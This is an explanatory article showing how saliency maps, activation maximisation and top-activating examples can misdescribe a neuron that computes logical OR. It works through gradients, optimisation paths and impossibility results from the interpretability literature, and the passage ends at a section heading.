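# How saliency maps, optimised inputs and top-activating examples misread a neuron: the OR function as a counterexample

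## What does it mean to say what a neuron computes?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it and outputs a single number, its activation. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it does something useful, such as labelling photographs correctly, but nobody decides what a particular neuron will respond to. Neuron interpretation is the attempt to find this out afterwards. Three common methods are to take the gradient of a neuron's activation, to optimise an input until it excites the neuron strongly, and to collect the real examples that excite it most. In their simple form, all three can misdescribe an ordinary neuron that computes the logical function OR, which fires when either of two things is present.

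### The arithmetic of one neuron

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function g:

activation = g(w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn + b)

A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An older choice is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 and levels off near 1. An activation is saturated when it has levelled off, so that small changes in the input hardly change it. A sigmoid saturates for both very negative and very positive sums, while a ReLU is flat only below zero and has no upper limit.

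Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example with small numbers. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and no bias receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666, and since the sum is positive the ReLU passes it on unchanged. A neighbour in the same layer has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is 0. (In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, many researchers use "neuron" for a filter that slides across the picture and yields a whole map of numbers. The arithmetic at each position is the same.)

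"What does this neuron compute?" can be a question about how its activation depends on the layer below, and the weights, the bias and g answer that completely. More often, the question is how the activation depends on the network's input, such as a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which is a list of 150,528 numbers. A neuron ten layers up still takes one weighted sum, but its activation as a function of the photograph depends on everything the lower layers have done. The neuron's weights are little help unless we know what the incoming numbers represent. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines the goal of an explanation as a human-interpretable approximation of the function from the network's input to the unit's activation.

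### OR, AND and XOR

Suppose the input has only two features, each either present or absent. Let x1 be 1 when an image contains a wheel and 0 otherwise, and let x2 be 1 when it contains a window and 0 otherwise. There are then four possible inputs, so a neuron is fully described by four numbers, its output for each input.

| x1 (wheel) | x2 (window) | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
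| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

OR is 1 when at least one feature is present, AND only when both are, and XOR ("exclusive or") when exactly one is. In ordinary algebra

OR = x1 + x2 − x1x2

AND = x1x2

When both features are present, x1 + x2 equals 2, so the formula for OR subtracts x1x2 to bring the result back to 1. This correction is the interaction of the two features, the amount by which their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. It is −1 for OR and +1 for AND. Other formulas give the same outputs for the four combinations of 0 and 1 but behave differently for inputs between 0 and 1, which matters when taking derivatives.

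A single ReLU neuron can compute AND exactly. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, a study of networks whose weights come from explicit construction with no training at all, uses

AND = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The sum inside ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is −1 with neither feature, 0 with one and 1 with both, so the neuron activates only when both are present. For OR, the obvious candidate is ReLU(x1 + x2), which gives 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 2 with both. This is a graded OR, because a strict OR would activate no more for two features than for one.

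No choice of weights makes a single ReLU neuron compute a strict OR. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) proves this in a few lines. Suppose ReLU(w1x1 + w2x2 + b) were a strict OR. With neither feature present, the output has to be 0, so b cannot be positive. With only the wheel present (x1 = 1, x2 = 0), the output has to be 1, so w1 + b = 1. Likewise, w2 + b = 1. With both present, the sum is w1 + w2 + b = (1 − b) + (1 − b) + b = 2 − b. Since b is not positive, this is at least 2, but a strict OR requires 1. A ReLU has no upper limit, so weights that raise the activation to 1 for each feature alone must raise it further when both are present.

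So a strict OR needs a ceiling from somewhere. One source is a saturating unit. The sigmoid σ(10x1 + 10x2 − 5) gives about 0.007 with no feature, 0.993 with one and 1.000 with two, which is a strict OR for practical purposes, and a unit that simply cuts its sum off at 1, min(1, x1 + x2), is one exactly. The other source is a second layer:

OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The inner ReLU outputs 1 when both features are absent and 0 otherwise, so subtracting its output from 1 gives 1 when at least one feature is present. The upper unit does this subtraction, so it computes NOT as a function of the inner ReLU's output and OR as a function of the network's input. Both descriptions are correct, so what a neuron computes depends on which input we mean.

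XOR is even harder, because no single weighted sum can separate the inputs with exactly one feature from the other two. Bates therefore builds it from several simpler gates over successive layers.

Real neurons are messier than any of these, but OR is a reasonable idealisation of a pattern that researchers report. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, such as one that activates for images of cats and for images of cars.

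### Three ways of looking at a neuron

A saliency map scores each part of one particular input, such as each pixel of an image. In the simplest version, the score is the derivative of the neuron's activation with respect to that part. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) classes the technique as sensitivity analysis. It is meant to show which small changes to that input would affect the activation.

Activation maximisation starts from an arbitrary input and changes it step by step until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. Feucht and Bau trace it to a 2009 proposal by Dumitru Erhan, who looked for the input that maximises the activation among inputs of a fixed overall size. The result is a feature visualisation, a synthetic picture of the input that activates the neuron most.

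Collecting top-activating examples needs no calculus. A researcher runs a dataset of real inputs through the network, ranks them by the neuron's activation and looks at the highest few.

These are sensible questions, but someone who asks what a neuron computes usually wants to know what it will do on the next input. Researchers criticised this gap well before language models started writing explanations of neurons. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos, then at Facebook, complained that the field relied too heavily on intuition. They pointed out that an evocative graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the graphic represents it faithfully.

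In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that many saliency methods gave nearly identical maps after all of a model's parameters were randomised, so those maps depended little on what the model had learned. In a 2017 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, people who saw saliency maps were no better at predicting what a visual question-answering system would do, and a later study by Alqaraawi and colleagues found only a weak improvement for new images. Leavitt and Morcos used a thought experiment from Ferenc Huszár to show how optimised inputs can mislead. If a neuron responds to random noise, which looks like television static, its "optimal" input may be a plain grey square, and someone who saw only that square would not guess that the neuron responds to static.

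They proposed turning pictures into hypotheses that experiments could disprove. In one example, they began with the claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of network function, which no experiment could contradict. They refined it into a prediction of how much accuracy on round objects should fall when a researcher removes neurons selective for curves. The same approach works for a single neuron. The claim "This is a wheel-and-window neuron" becomes testable only when it includes a predicted activation for an image with a wheel and no window.

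### Prediction as the standard

That suggests judging all three methods by whether their explanations let a reader predict a neuron's activation on unseen inputs. Leavitt and Morcos asked for more than this, because they also wanted to know what the rest of the network does with an activation. They also doubted that single neurons were the right thing to study. But an explanation that fails this narrower test has not described the neuron's response.

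An explanation of a neuron should predict its low activations as well as its high ones. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that fires for pets, meaning a dog or a cat. They test it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "dog" covers two of the three pictures that activate the neuron, while "pet" and "animal" both cover all three. Anyone who checks explanations only against the strongly activating pictures will therefore rate "animal" as highly as "pet", although "animal" wrongly predicts that the neuron fires for the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

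Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned the standard into a score. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. Then GPT-4, given only the explanation, predicted the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) in a set of texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Variants are still in use. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) defines its score as the same correlation on held-out data. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) objects that the predictor is itself an opaque model, so a high score may reflect the predictor's skill at guessing patterns more than the quality of the explanation.

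The choice of test inputs is a more serious weakness. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) wrote new sentences to test 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored 0.8 or better. Neurons fired in 64% of the cases where their explanations predicted they would, and the explanations covered half of the cases where neurons fired. Huang and colleagues attributed the gap between the high scores and these results to the scoring set, which held ten text samples per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and the explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001". Random text hardly ever contains "2001", so the false half of the explanation almost never lowers its score.

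An OR neuron can be mistaken for an AND neuron in this way. The two functions give the same output when both features are present or both are absent, and differ only when one feature appears without the other. If the four possible inputs are equally common, "AND" is a poor explanation of an OR neuron. Its correlation with the neuron's activations is 1/3, lower than the 0.58 for "wheel" alone. But if 90 of 100 images contain neither feature, 8 contain both, one contains only a wheel and one contains only a window, the correlation rises to 0.88. That is above the 0.8 that marked the best explanations of GPT-2 XL, and without the two single-feature images the correlation would be 1. An explanation has therefore passed the prediction test only if the test included inputs for which competing explanations predict different activations.

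### The counterexample

When an image contains both a wheel and a window, the activation of a strict OR neuron for those features has zero gradient with respect to each, so a saliency map marks neither. Deleting one feature does not help. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a two-input network of this kind to show that setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged. An optimised input can contain both a wheel and a window, and so can the top-activating images, just as they would for an AND neuron. Someone looking at the saliency map may conclude that neither feature matters, while someone looking at the optimised input or top-activating images may conclude that the neuron requires both. Neither would predict that the neuron fires at full strength for an image with a wheel and no window.

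## What does the gradient show when a neuron computes OR?

The gradient of a neuron's activation consists of one derivative for each part of the input. Each derivative is the rate at which the activation changes when that part changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. A simple saliency map displays these derivatives as brightness.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) described the method that many later papers start from. They began with a linear model, which scores an image by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding the results, so a large weight means an important pixel. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but very close to a particular image its score is almost a linear function, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at that image. Simonyan and colleagues therefore computed these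 derivatives, ignored their signs, and kept the largest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel. The whole map takes one backward pass through the network, a calculation also used in training. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to Bayesian classification in 2010.

The maps did carry information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition, although their network had been trained only on image labels, without object positions. With five guesses per image, their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training was not limited to image labels.

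"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" gives a second interpretation of the derivative: it shows which pixels need the least change to move the score the most. This is equivalent to importance in a linear model, but not for an OR neuron.

### The gradients of OR and AND

The derivative of OR = x1 + x2 − x1x2 with respect to x1 (the wheel) is 1 − x2, and its derivative with respect to x2 (the window) is 1 − x1. For AND = x1x2, the derivatives are x2 and x1. Each gradient in this table gives the derivative for the wheel first.

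| Input (x1, x2) | OR activation | OR gradient | AND activation | AND gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) neither | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) wheel only | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) window only | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) both | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) |

When the image contains only a wheel, the OR gradient gives the wheel a score of 1 and the window a score of 0, which reasonably explains why the neuron is firing. When the image contains both, both scores are 0. The wheel's derivative is 1 − x2, which depends only on the window. When a window is present, x2 is 1 and the neuron is fully active, so changing the wheel has no effect. The same is true of changing the window when a wheel is present.

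So each zero is correct as long as the other feature remains. It is a mistake to conclude from the two zeros that neither feature contributes to the activation, because removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. This joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects because the features interact, and the gradient has no entry for an interaction.

The AND neuron also has a blank map, but for images with neither feature. When only the wheel is present, its map marks the window, which is the missing feature. The gradient of OR at any input equals the gradient of AND at the input with both values reversed, because OR is NOT applied to the AND of the two absences. A researcher is more likely to examine the images that give the OR neuron a blank map, because the neuron is fully active on them. The AND neuron is inactive when its map is blank, and few people ask why a neuron did not respond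 to a picture with none of its features.

### The same neuron as a sigmoid

The blank map might be specific to the polynomial, so the sigmoid neuron σ(10x1 + 10x2 − 5) is a fairer test because it has the form of a unit in a real network. Its derivative with respect to either feature is 10σ(1 − σ), where σ is the activation. With only a wheel, the activation is 0.993 and the derivative is about 0.066. With a wheel and a window, the activation is almost exactly 1 and the derivative is about 0.000003, more than 20,000 times smaller.

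With the sigmoid, unlike the polynomial, both features always get the same score because both have the weight 10. For an image with a wheel and no window, the map gives the absent window the same score as the wheel. That score, 0.066, also understates the wheel's contribution, since removing the wheel lowers the activation from 0.993 to 0.007. Nearly all of that drop happens at values between absent and present, where the curve is steep. The slope reaches 2.5 when x1 + x2 = 0.5, but none of the four inputs lies there.

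When both features are present, the graded OR neuron ReLU(x1 + x2) has a derivative of 1 for each, so its saliency map marks the wheel and the window equally. The AND neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has the same derivatives at that input, so its map is identical. For a strict OR, the map at that input is empty.

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT, their alternative to the gradient, with a two-input network that is the same as the two-layer strict OR described earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), although they don't call it OR. When the two inputs add up to more than 1, the hidden ReLU is off and the gradient is zero for both. Shrikumar and colleagues present this as a case of saturation.

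*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of their paper, made the point with a network less like OR. Its output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1. At the second point both gradients are zero, again because a ReLU has switched off, even though changing the inputs from 0 to −1 changed the output. This version also gives the sigmoid of the sum of two inputs, each set to 100, as an example of redundant features.

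### Removing one feature at a time

The polynomial for OR is linear in each variable separately, so its derivative with respect to the wheel equals the change in activation between no wheel and a wheel. With a window present, that change is 1 − 1 = 0. The zero therefore doesn't arise because derivatives describe infinitely small changes. A researcher who painted the wheel out of the photograph and ran the network again would also find no change in activation, and would find none after restoring the wheel and painting out the window.

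Štrumbelj and Kononenko made this argument explicitly about OR in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), several years before DeepLIFT. They criticised two methods from 2008 that explain a prediction by perturbing one feature at a time and averaging the results. For "1 OR 1", the result is 1 whether the first value is set to 0 or 1, so the average is also 1 and the first value appears irrelevant. The same is true of the second value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko called this explanation incorrect and attributed the error to disjunction and other forms of redundancy. They cited their 2009 paper for further examples, so the argument is probably older than 2010.

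Many methods share this weakness. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists several that score a feature by removing it alone, including occlusion, which covers part of an image, and permutation tests, which shuffle one feature's values across a dataset. Occlusion explains a single image, so it will miss both features whenever both are present. Permutation tests are less affected because they average over a dataset, and they will detect the wheel as long as the dataset includes enough images without a window.

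It is hard to know whether a score of 0 is wrong in a trained network, because nobody knows what the network computes. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights by hand in LSTMs, which are networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. One of these LSTMs detects whether a string of letters contains an "a" followed at some point by a "b", or any of three other such pairs. The string "aacb" contains the first pair, and either "a" would be enough. Occlusion gave both of them a score of 0, since deleting one leaves the other to pair with the "b". Gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the value of the input, also gave both a score of 0. The "b", which has no substitute, got a positive score.

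*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies methods for finding circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a given task. One family of methods tests connections one at a time and permanently discards any whose removal hardly affects the output. At an OR gate with two incoming connections, such a method discards the first because the second is sufficient, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. It therefore finds only one of the two connections, and which one depends on the order of testing. A faster family ranks all connections by gradient before removing any. According to Chen and colleagues, this family finds none of an OR gate's connections, while both families recover AND gates completely. They checked this with a small one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) built to contain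 such gates. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) starts from the same asymmetry between AND and OR.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers call this difficulty overdetermination, which occurs when an effect has several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) brought it into the discussion of neural networks with a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. On the counterfactual account of causation that David Lewis formalised in 1973, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw only if the bottle would have survived without it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so on this account the shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw. By the same reasoning, it does not depend on Billy's throw either.

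In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons feed a third. Either one alone raises the third neuron's activation to about the same level, and both together raise it only slightly more, for instance because the activation has reached the upper plateau of a logistic curve. The sigmoid neuron above behaves this way.

One objection is that networks are continuous, so a redundant cause should still leave a small trace. Removing the wheel from an image with both features does lower the sigmoid's activation by about 0.007. Mueller answers that researchers usually set a threshold and discard every component whose effect falls below it. A threshold of 1% of the activation would discard the wheel, and then the window as well if the researcher tested it with the wheel restored.

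It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several causes in a network promote the same effect, their contributions often add up, so each has a measurable effect. This is the case in the graded OR, where removing one of two features halves the activation from 2 to 1. Most of the redundancy that researchers had already documented was preemption, in which one cause disables the other, as when Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's passes through empty air. In language models, some components perform a function only after a researcher removes the component that normally performs it. Removing components one at a time detects the first component in such a pair but misses the backup.

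### More than two features

With more features, the gradient of an OR is nonzero on a shrinking share of inputs. For n features, strict OR is

OR = 1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2)…(1 − xn)

The derivative of OR with respect to x1 is (1 − x2)…(1 − xn), which is 1 when every other feature is absent and 0 if any is present. If each feature is present independently with probability 1/2, the other n − 1 features are all absent with probability 2^−(n−1). This is the probability that changing x1 changes the output, which is called the influence of x1 in the theory of Boolean functions. It is 1/2 for two features and 1/512 for ten.

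Ten features give 1,024 possible inputs. The OR neuron fires on 1,023 of them, but the saliency map is blank on 1,013. Only the input with no features and the ten inputs with a single feature produce a map that isn't blank. A feature of a ten-way AND also has an influence of 1/512, since it can change the output only when the other nine are all present, so influence alone cannot distinguish AND from OR.

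Saliency maps often do better than the assumption of coin-flip features suggests. Suppose each of the ten features appears independently in only 1% of images. Then about 96% of the images that activate the neuron contain exactly one feature, and the gradient of the polynomial identifies it correctly. Saliency maps do better when features are rare and unrelated, but wheels and windows are common and appear together on cars. In the earlier example of 100 images, eight of the ten that activate the neuron contain both features, so their maps would be blank.

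### What the gradient gets right

All of these zeros are correct derivatives. The gradient shows whether slight damage to the wheel would change the neuron's response, and for an image with a wheel and a window, it would not. The second interpretation that Simonyan and colleagues gave, about the smallest change with the largest effect, therefore holds in the OR example. Readers go wrong when they take the score as a measure of importance, a reading encouraged by the paper's comparison with the weights of a linear model.

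In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish three senses in which a feature may be unimportant to a function. A feature is globally null if the function never depends on it. It is locally null at an input if the function does not depend on it in some small region around that input. It is pointwise null at an input if the function's derivative with respect to the feature is zero there. Under suitable smoothness conditions, a globally null feature is also locally null at every input, and a locally null feature is also pointwise null.

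The OR neuron shows that the converses of these implications are false. For the unit min(1, x1 + x2), the wheel is locally null when both features are fully present, since the activation stays at 1 in a small region around that input. It is not globally null, because the wheel alone determines the activation when there is no window. For the polynomial x1 + x2 − x1x2, the wheel's derivative is zero at the same input, but the wheel is not even locally null, because its derivative rises to 0.1 if the window fades from 1 to 0.9.

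The gradient is useful as evidence in only one direction. If the derivative with respect to the wheel is nonzero on any image, the neuron's activation depends on the wheel, whatever other images show. A zero derivative establishes much less, because the neuron might ignore wheels or a wheel might be sufficient to activate it. A researcher who collects gradients over many varied images may therefore find a dependence that does not appear in a single blank map.

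Most users take a feature's importance to mean its share of the credit for the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning this credit, describes a common requirement called completeness. The scores of all features should add up to the difference between the output and the output for some baseline input. If the baseline is an image with neither feature, the OR neuron's activation is 1 higher for an image with both, but the gradient scores add up to 0 instead of 1. Several later methods, including DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, are designed to satisfy completeness.

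### Saturation in trained networks

Whether this affects real saliency maps depends on how often trained networks operate on the flat part of their curves. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, measured this in a 22-layer image classifier with the GoogLeNet design. They raised the brightness of thirty random ImageNet images from black to full in steps, recording the score of the winning class at each step. The score levelled off before full brightness for every image, and at about a fifth of full brightness for most of them.

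Some flattening of the class scores is expected, because the final step, the softmax, squeezes them between 0 and 1. But the scores before the softmax also levelled off, as did the activations in the middle layers. The effect also appeared in images whose final score was well below 1, so it wasn't limited to confident predictions. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well.

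Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of a saliency map in this situation. The network labelled their photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.994, yet most of the bright pixels in the map lay to the left of the camera and above it. When they blacked out parts of those areas, the score rose to 0.997. Programs that draw saliency maps usually show only the relative sizes of the derivatives, so a map does not appear blank when all of them are tiny. It shows whichever pixels still have a little effect, and a reader cannot tell from the picture that even the brightest pixels barely change the score.

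This experiment is evidence of flat regions, but it doesn't show that any neuron computes OR. Dimming a photograph of a camera changes all its pixels together and leaves every part of the camera in the picture, so the flattening may partly reflect the network's low sensitivity to brightness. How much saturation occurs also depends on the task. When Shrikumar and colleagues tested attribution methods on handwritten digits in 2017, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, which they took as a sign that saturation was not common in that data.

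Hao could control saturation in the hand-built networks by changing one constant. Raising it from 4 to 8 saturated the units further but changed the network's output for a test string only from 0.761 to 0.762. At 8, gradient × input produced a map of zeros.

A more recent case is attribution patching in language models, which uses the gradient to estimate what would happen if one component's activation were replaced with its value from a different text. It makes this estimate for all components at once. *AtP* (2024) examined the components that the estimate wrongly rated as unimportant. Many were keys and queries, which a model uses to compute how much each word attends to the others, and the estimate probably failed because the attention had saturated. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), with experiments on models of up to 9 billion parameters, found that most of the error comes from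 how the rest of the network responds to the altered component, and little from the component itself. The gradient's error for an OR neuron arises in the same place. The wheel detector that feeds the neuron may respond smoothly to wheels, but the OR neuron's response to the detector's signal has a flat stretch.

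## What does an input optimised to excite an OR neuron look like?

Activation maximisation uses the gradient hundreds of times to make a new image, whereas a saliency map uses it once, on an existing image. For an OR neuron, the new image can show a wheel, a window or both, depending on the starting point, the limits the researcher sets and when the process stops.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, describe a recent version, which they applied to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It starts from random noise. A program computes the gradient of the chosen neuron's activation and moves the input a short way along it, while the network's weights stay fixed:

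new input = old input + η × gradient

Here η (eta) is the step size. The program repeats this 1,000 times, and the last input is the feature visualisation. In general the process finds only a local maximum, an input that no small change can improve, so a very different input may excite the neuron more.

The procedure also needs a constraint. Without one, the image fills with fine, noisy patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in photographs (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017, *Feature Visualization*). Some researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Others shift, scale and rotate the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes can grow. Zhu and Cangelosi do this and also describe the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which suppresses fine noise. A stronger constraint is to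 search only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the generative model. For example, a generative model trained on photographs of cars might add windows to any picture with wheels, whether or not the neuron responds to windows.

### Following the gradient

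The OR neuron is again x1 + x2 − x1x2, but each feature can have any value from 0 to 1, so 0.1 is a faint wheel or window. Both values must stay in this range during optimisation. The gradient is (1 − x2, 1 − x1), and the step size is 0.1.

At the starting point (0.1, 0.1), the gradient is (0.9, 0.9), so the first step moves the input to (0.19, 0.19) and the second to (0.271, 0.271). Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, and after 43 steps both values are above 0.99. The resulting picture shows a complete wheel and a complete window. Optimising the input for the AND neuron x1x2 from the same starting point produces the same picture.

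From the start (0.6, 0.1), the gradient is (0.9, 0.4). The wheel grows faster because its derivative, 1 − x2, is large while the window is faint. The window's derivative, 1 − x1, shrinks as the wheel grows, so the window grows more and more slowly. After five steps the process ends at (1, 0.21), where the wheel cannot grow further and the window's derivative is zero.

With very small steps, the end point is about (1, 0.19). Along the way, (1 − x1)² and (1 − x2)² shrink at the same rate, so (1 − x2)² − (1 − x1)² stays at its starting value of 0.81 − 0.16 = 0.65. When x1 reaches 1, (1 − x2)² must therefore equal 0.65, which makes x2 about 0.19.

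This second picture shows a wheel with a trace of a window. Someone who saw it would probably call the neuron a wheel detector and predict no response to a window alone, even though a window alone activates it fully. Starting the optimisation at (0.1, 0.6) would instead produce a window with a trace of a wheel, which would obscure the neuron's response to a wheel alone.

The activation is 1 wherever the wheel or the window is complete, including at both end points, so which one the process reaches depends only on where it starts. If starting points are spread evenly over the square, about 46% end with the weaker feature at more than half strength. Starting points with faint and nearly equal traces of both features usually end with both. From (0.12, 0.10), for example, the process ends at about (1, 0.81).

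For the AND neuron, the derivative with respect to the window is x1, which grows along with the wheel. Even from the uneven start, the window therefore keeps growing until the input reaches (1, 1). A picture with a wheel, hardly any window and an activation close to the maximum is thus good evidence against AND, while a picture with both features is compatible with either function.

### How the constraint decides the picture

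Erhan's original 2009 proposal fixed the overall size of the input. With two features, x1² + x2² stays constant, say at 1, so the inputs lie on a quarter of a circle and a stronger wheel requires a fainter window. The best input on this arc can differ from the best input in the square.

| Neuron | Best input in the square | Best input on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Graded OR: ReLU(x1 + x2) | both features complete | both equal, (0.71, 0.71) |
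| Strict OR: max(x1, x2) | any with a complete wheel or window | one feature alone |
| Strict OR: x1 + x2 − x1x2 | any with a complete wheel or window | one feature alone |
| Strict OR: σ(10x1 + 10x2 − 5) | both features complete | both equal, (0.71, 0.71) |
| Strict OR: min(1, x1 + x2) | any where the values add up to at least 1 | every input |
| AND: x1x2 | both features complete | both equal, (0.71, 0.71) |

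On the circle, the graded OR outputs 1.41 when both features are equal and 1 when only one is present. max(x1, x2) outputs 0.71 when they are equal and 1 when only one is present, so the order is reversed.

The four strict ORs agree, exactly or very nearly, on the four inputs that define the function. They differ noticeably only when features are partly present, and the optimiser works entirely with such inputs. The sigmoid still rises slightly with the second feature, so it has the same best input as an AND neuron under both constraints. The unit min(1, x1 + x2) is at its maximum wherever x1 + x2 ≥ 1, so the optimiser stops at the first such input it reaches. Starting from (0.1, 0.1), it stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the wheel and the window are each half present.

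### Why the best input cannot identify the function

Some of this trouble arises because several inputs can tie for the highest activation. If a neuron had only one best input, and a perfect optimiser always found it, the starting point would no longer matter. But we still couldn't tell from that input whether the neuron computes OR or AND.

To see this, mix each function with a little of the average of the two features. Let e be a small positive number, such as 0.1, and define

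F = (1 − e)(x1 + x2 − x1x2) + e(x1 + x2)/2

G = (1 − e)x1x2 + e(x1 + x2)/2

F is almost an OR and G is almost an AND. Inside the square, neither OR nor AND exceeds 1, and the average reaches 1 only at (1, 1), so F and G both reach their maximum of 1 only at (1, 1). By the same reasoning, both reach their minimum of 0 only at (0, 0). Yet for a wheel without a window, F is 1 − e/2 and G is e/2, which are 0.95 and 0.05 when e = 0.1.

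The best input, the worst input and the activation at each are identical for F and G, so a reader who knows only these has to make the same prediction for both neurons. The true activations for a wheel alone are 0.9 apart, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.45 for one of the two. Someone who ignored the pictures and always answered 0.5 would do no worse. The argument also holds without polynomials. Replacing OR with min(1, x1 + x2) and AND with ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) leaves the values at the four corners unchanged, and a small ReLU network can compute both mixtures exactly.

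Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved general theorems of this kind in *Don't trust your eyes*. In their setup, the reader gets the same evidence, the highest and lowest points of a function with its values there, and can use any method to predict the function at other inputs. Always predicting the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum limits the error to half the range. Their first theorem is that for several broad classes of function, including neural networks and monotonic functions, no method can guarantee a smaller error.

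Their proof uses two functions along a line from the worst input to the best. The first stays at the minimum until halfway and then climbs to the maximum, while the second reaches the maximum by halfway and stays there. With position along the line measured as (x1 + x2)/2, the first is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), an AND, and the second is min(1, x1 + x2), an OR. The halfway point corresponds to one feature alone, where the AND is 0 and the OR is 1. Each function is flat along part of the line, so its best or worst input is not unique. F and G each have a unique best input and a unique worst input, and almost the same error remains.

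Geirhos and colleagues summarised their results in a table that shows, for each class of function, whether the reader can predict the value exactly, whether they can predict it approximately, and whether they can at least tell if it is nearer the maximum or the minimum. The first two answers are the same for every class, so they share a column here.

| What the reader knows about the function | Can predict the value? | Can tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
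|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

("Linear" here allows a constant term.) A "No" means that nearly every function in the class shares its visualisation with another function in the class, and that the reader's predictions fail badly for at least one such function. Some predictions may still be right. The row for monotonic functions matters most because OR and AND are both monotonic, meaning that adding a feature never lowers the activation. Knowing that a neuron is monotonic would therefore not help a reader choose between them. The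 answer to the last question, when asked about a wheel alone, differs between OR and AND.

Even a linear function can be impossible to identify from the inputs that minimise and maximise it. For example, x1 and 1 − x2 both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

These theorems concern the worst case, and training may rarely produce such awkward pairs. Geirhos and colleagues reply to this objection that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily produce, but they leave open how often it does. They also had to account for an earlier experiment by Borowski and colleagues, in which people used visualisations to pick which of two photographs activated a neuron more strongly, and did better than chance. This result is consistent with the theorems, because a person's guesses may happen to be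 right for the particular neurons tested, but the person has no way of knowing in advance which neurons they will be right for.

### Optimised images inside a network

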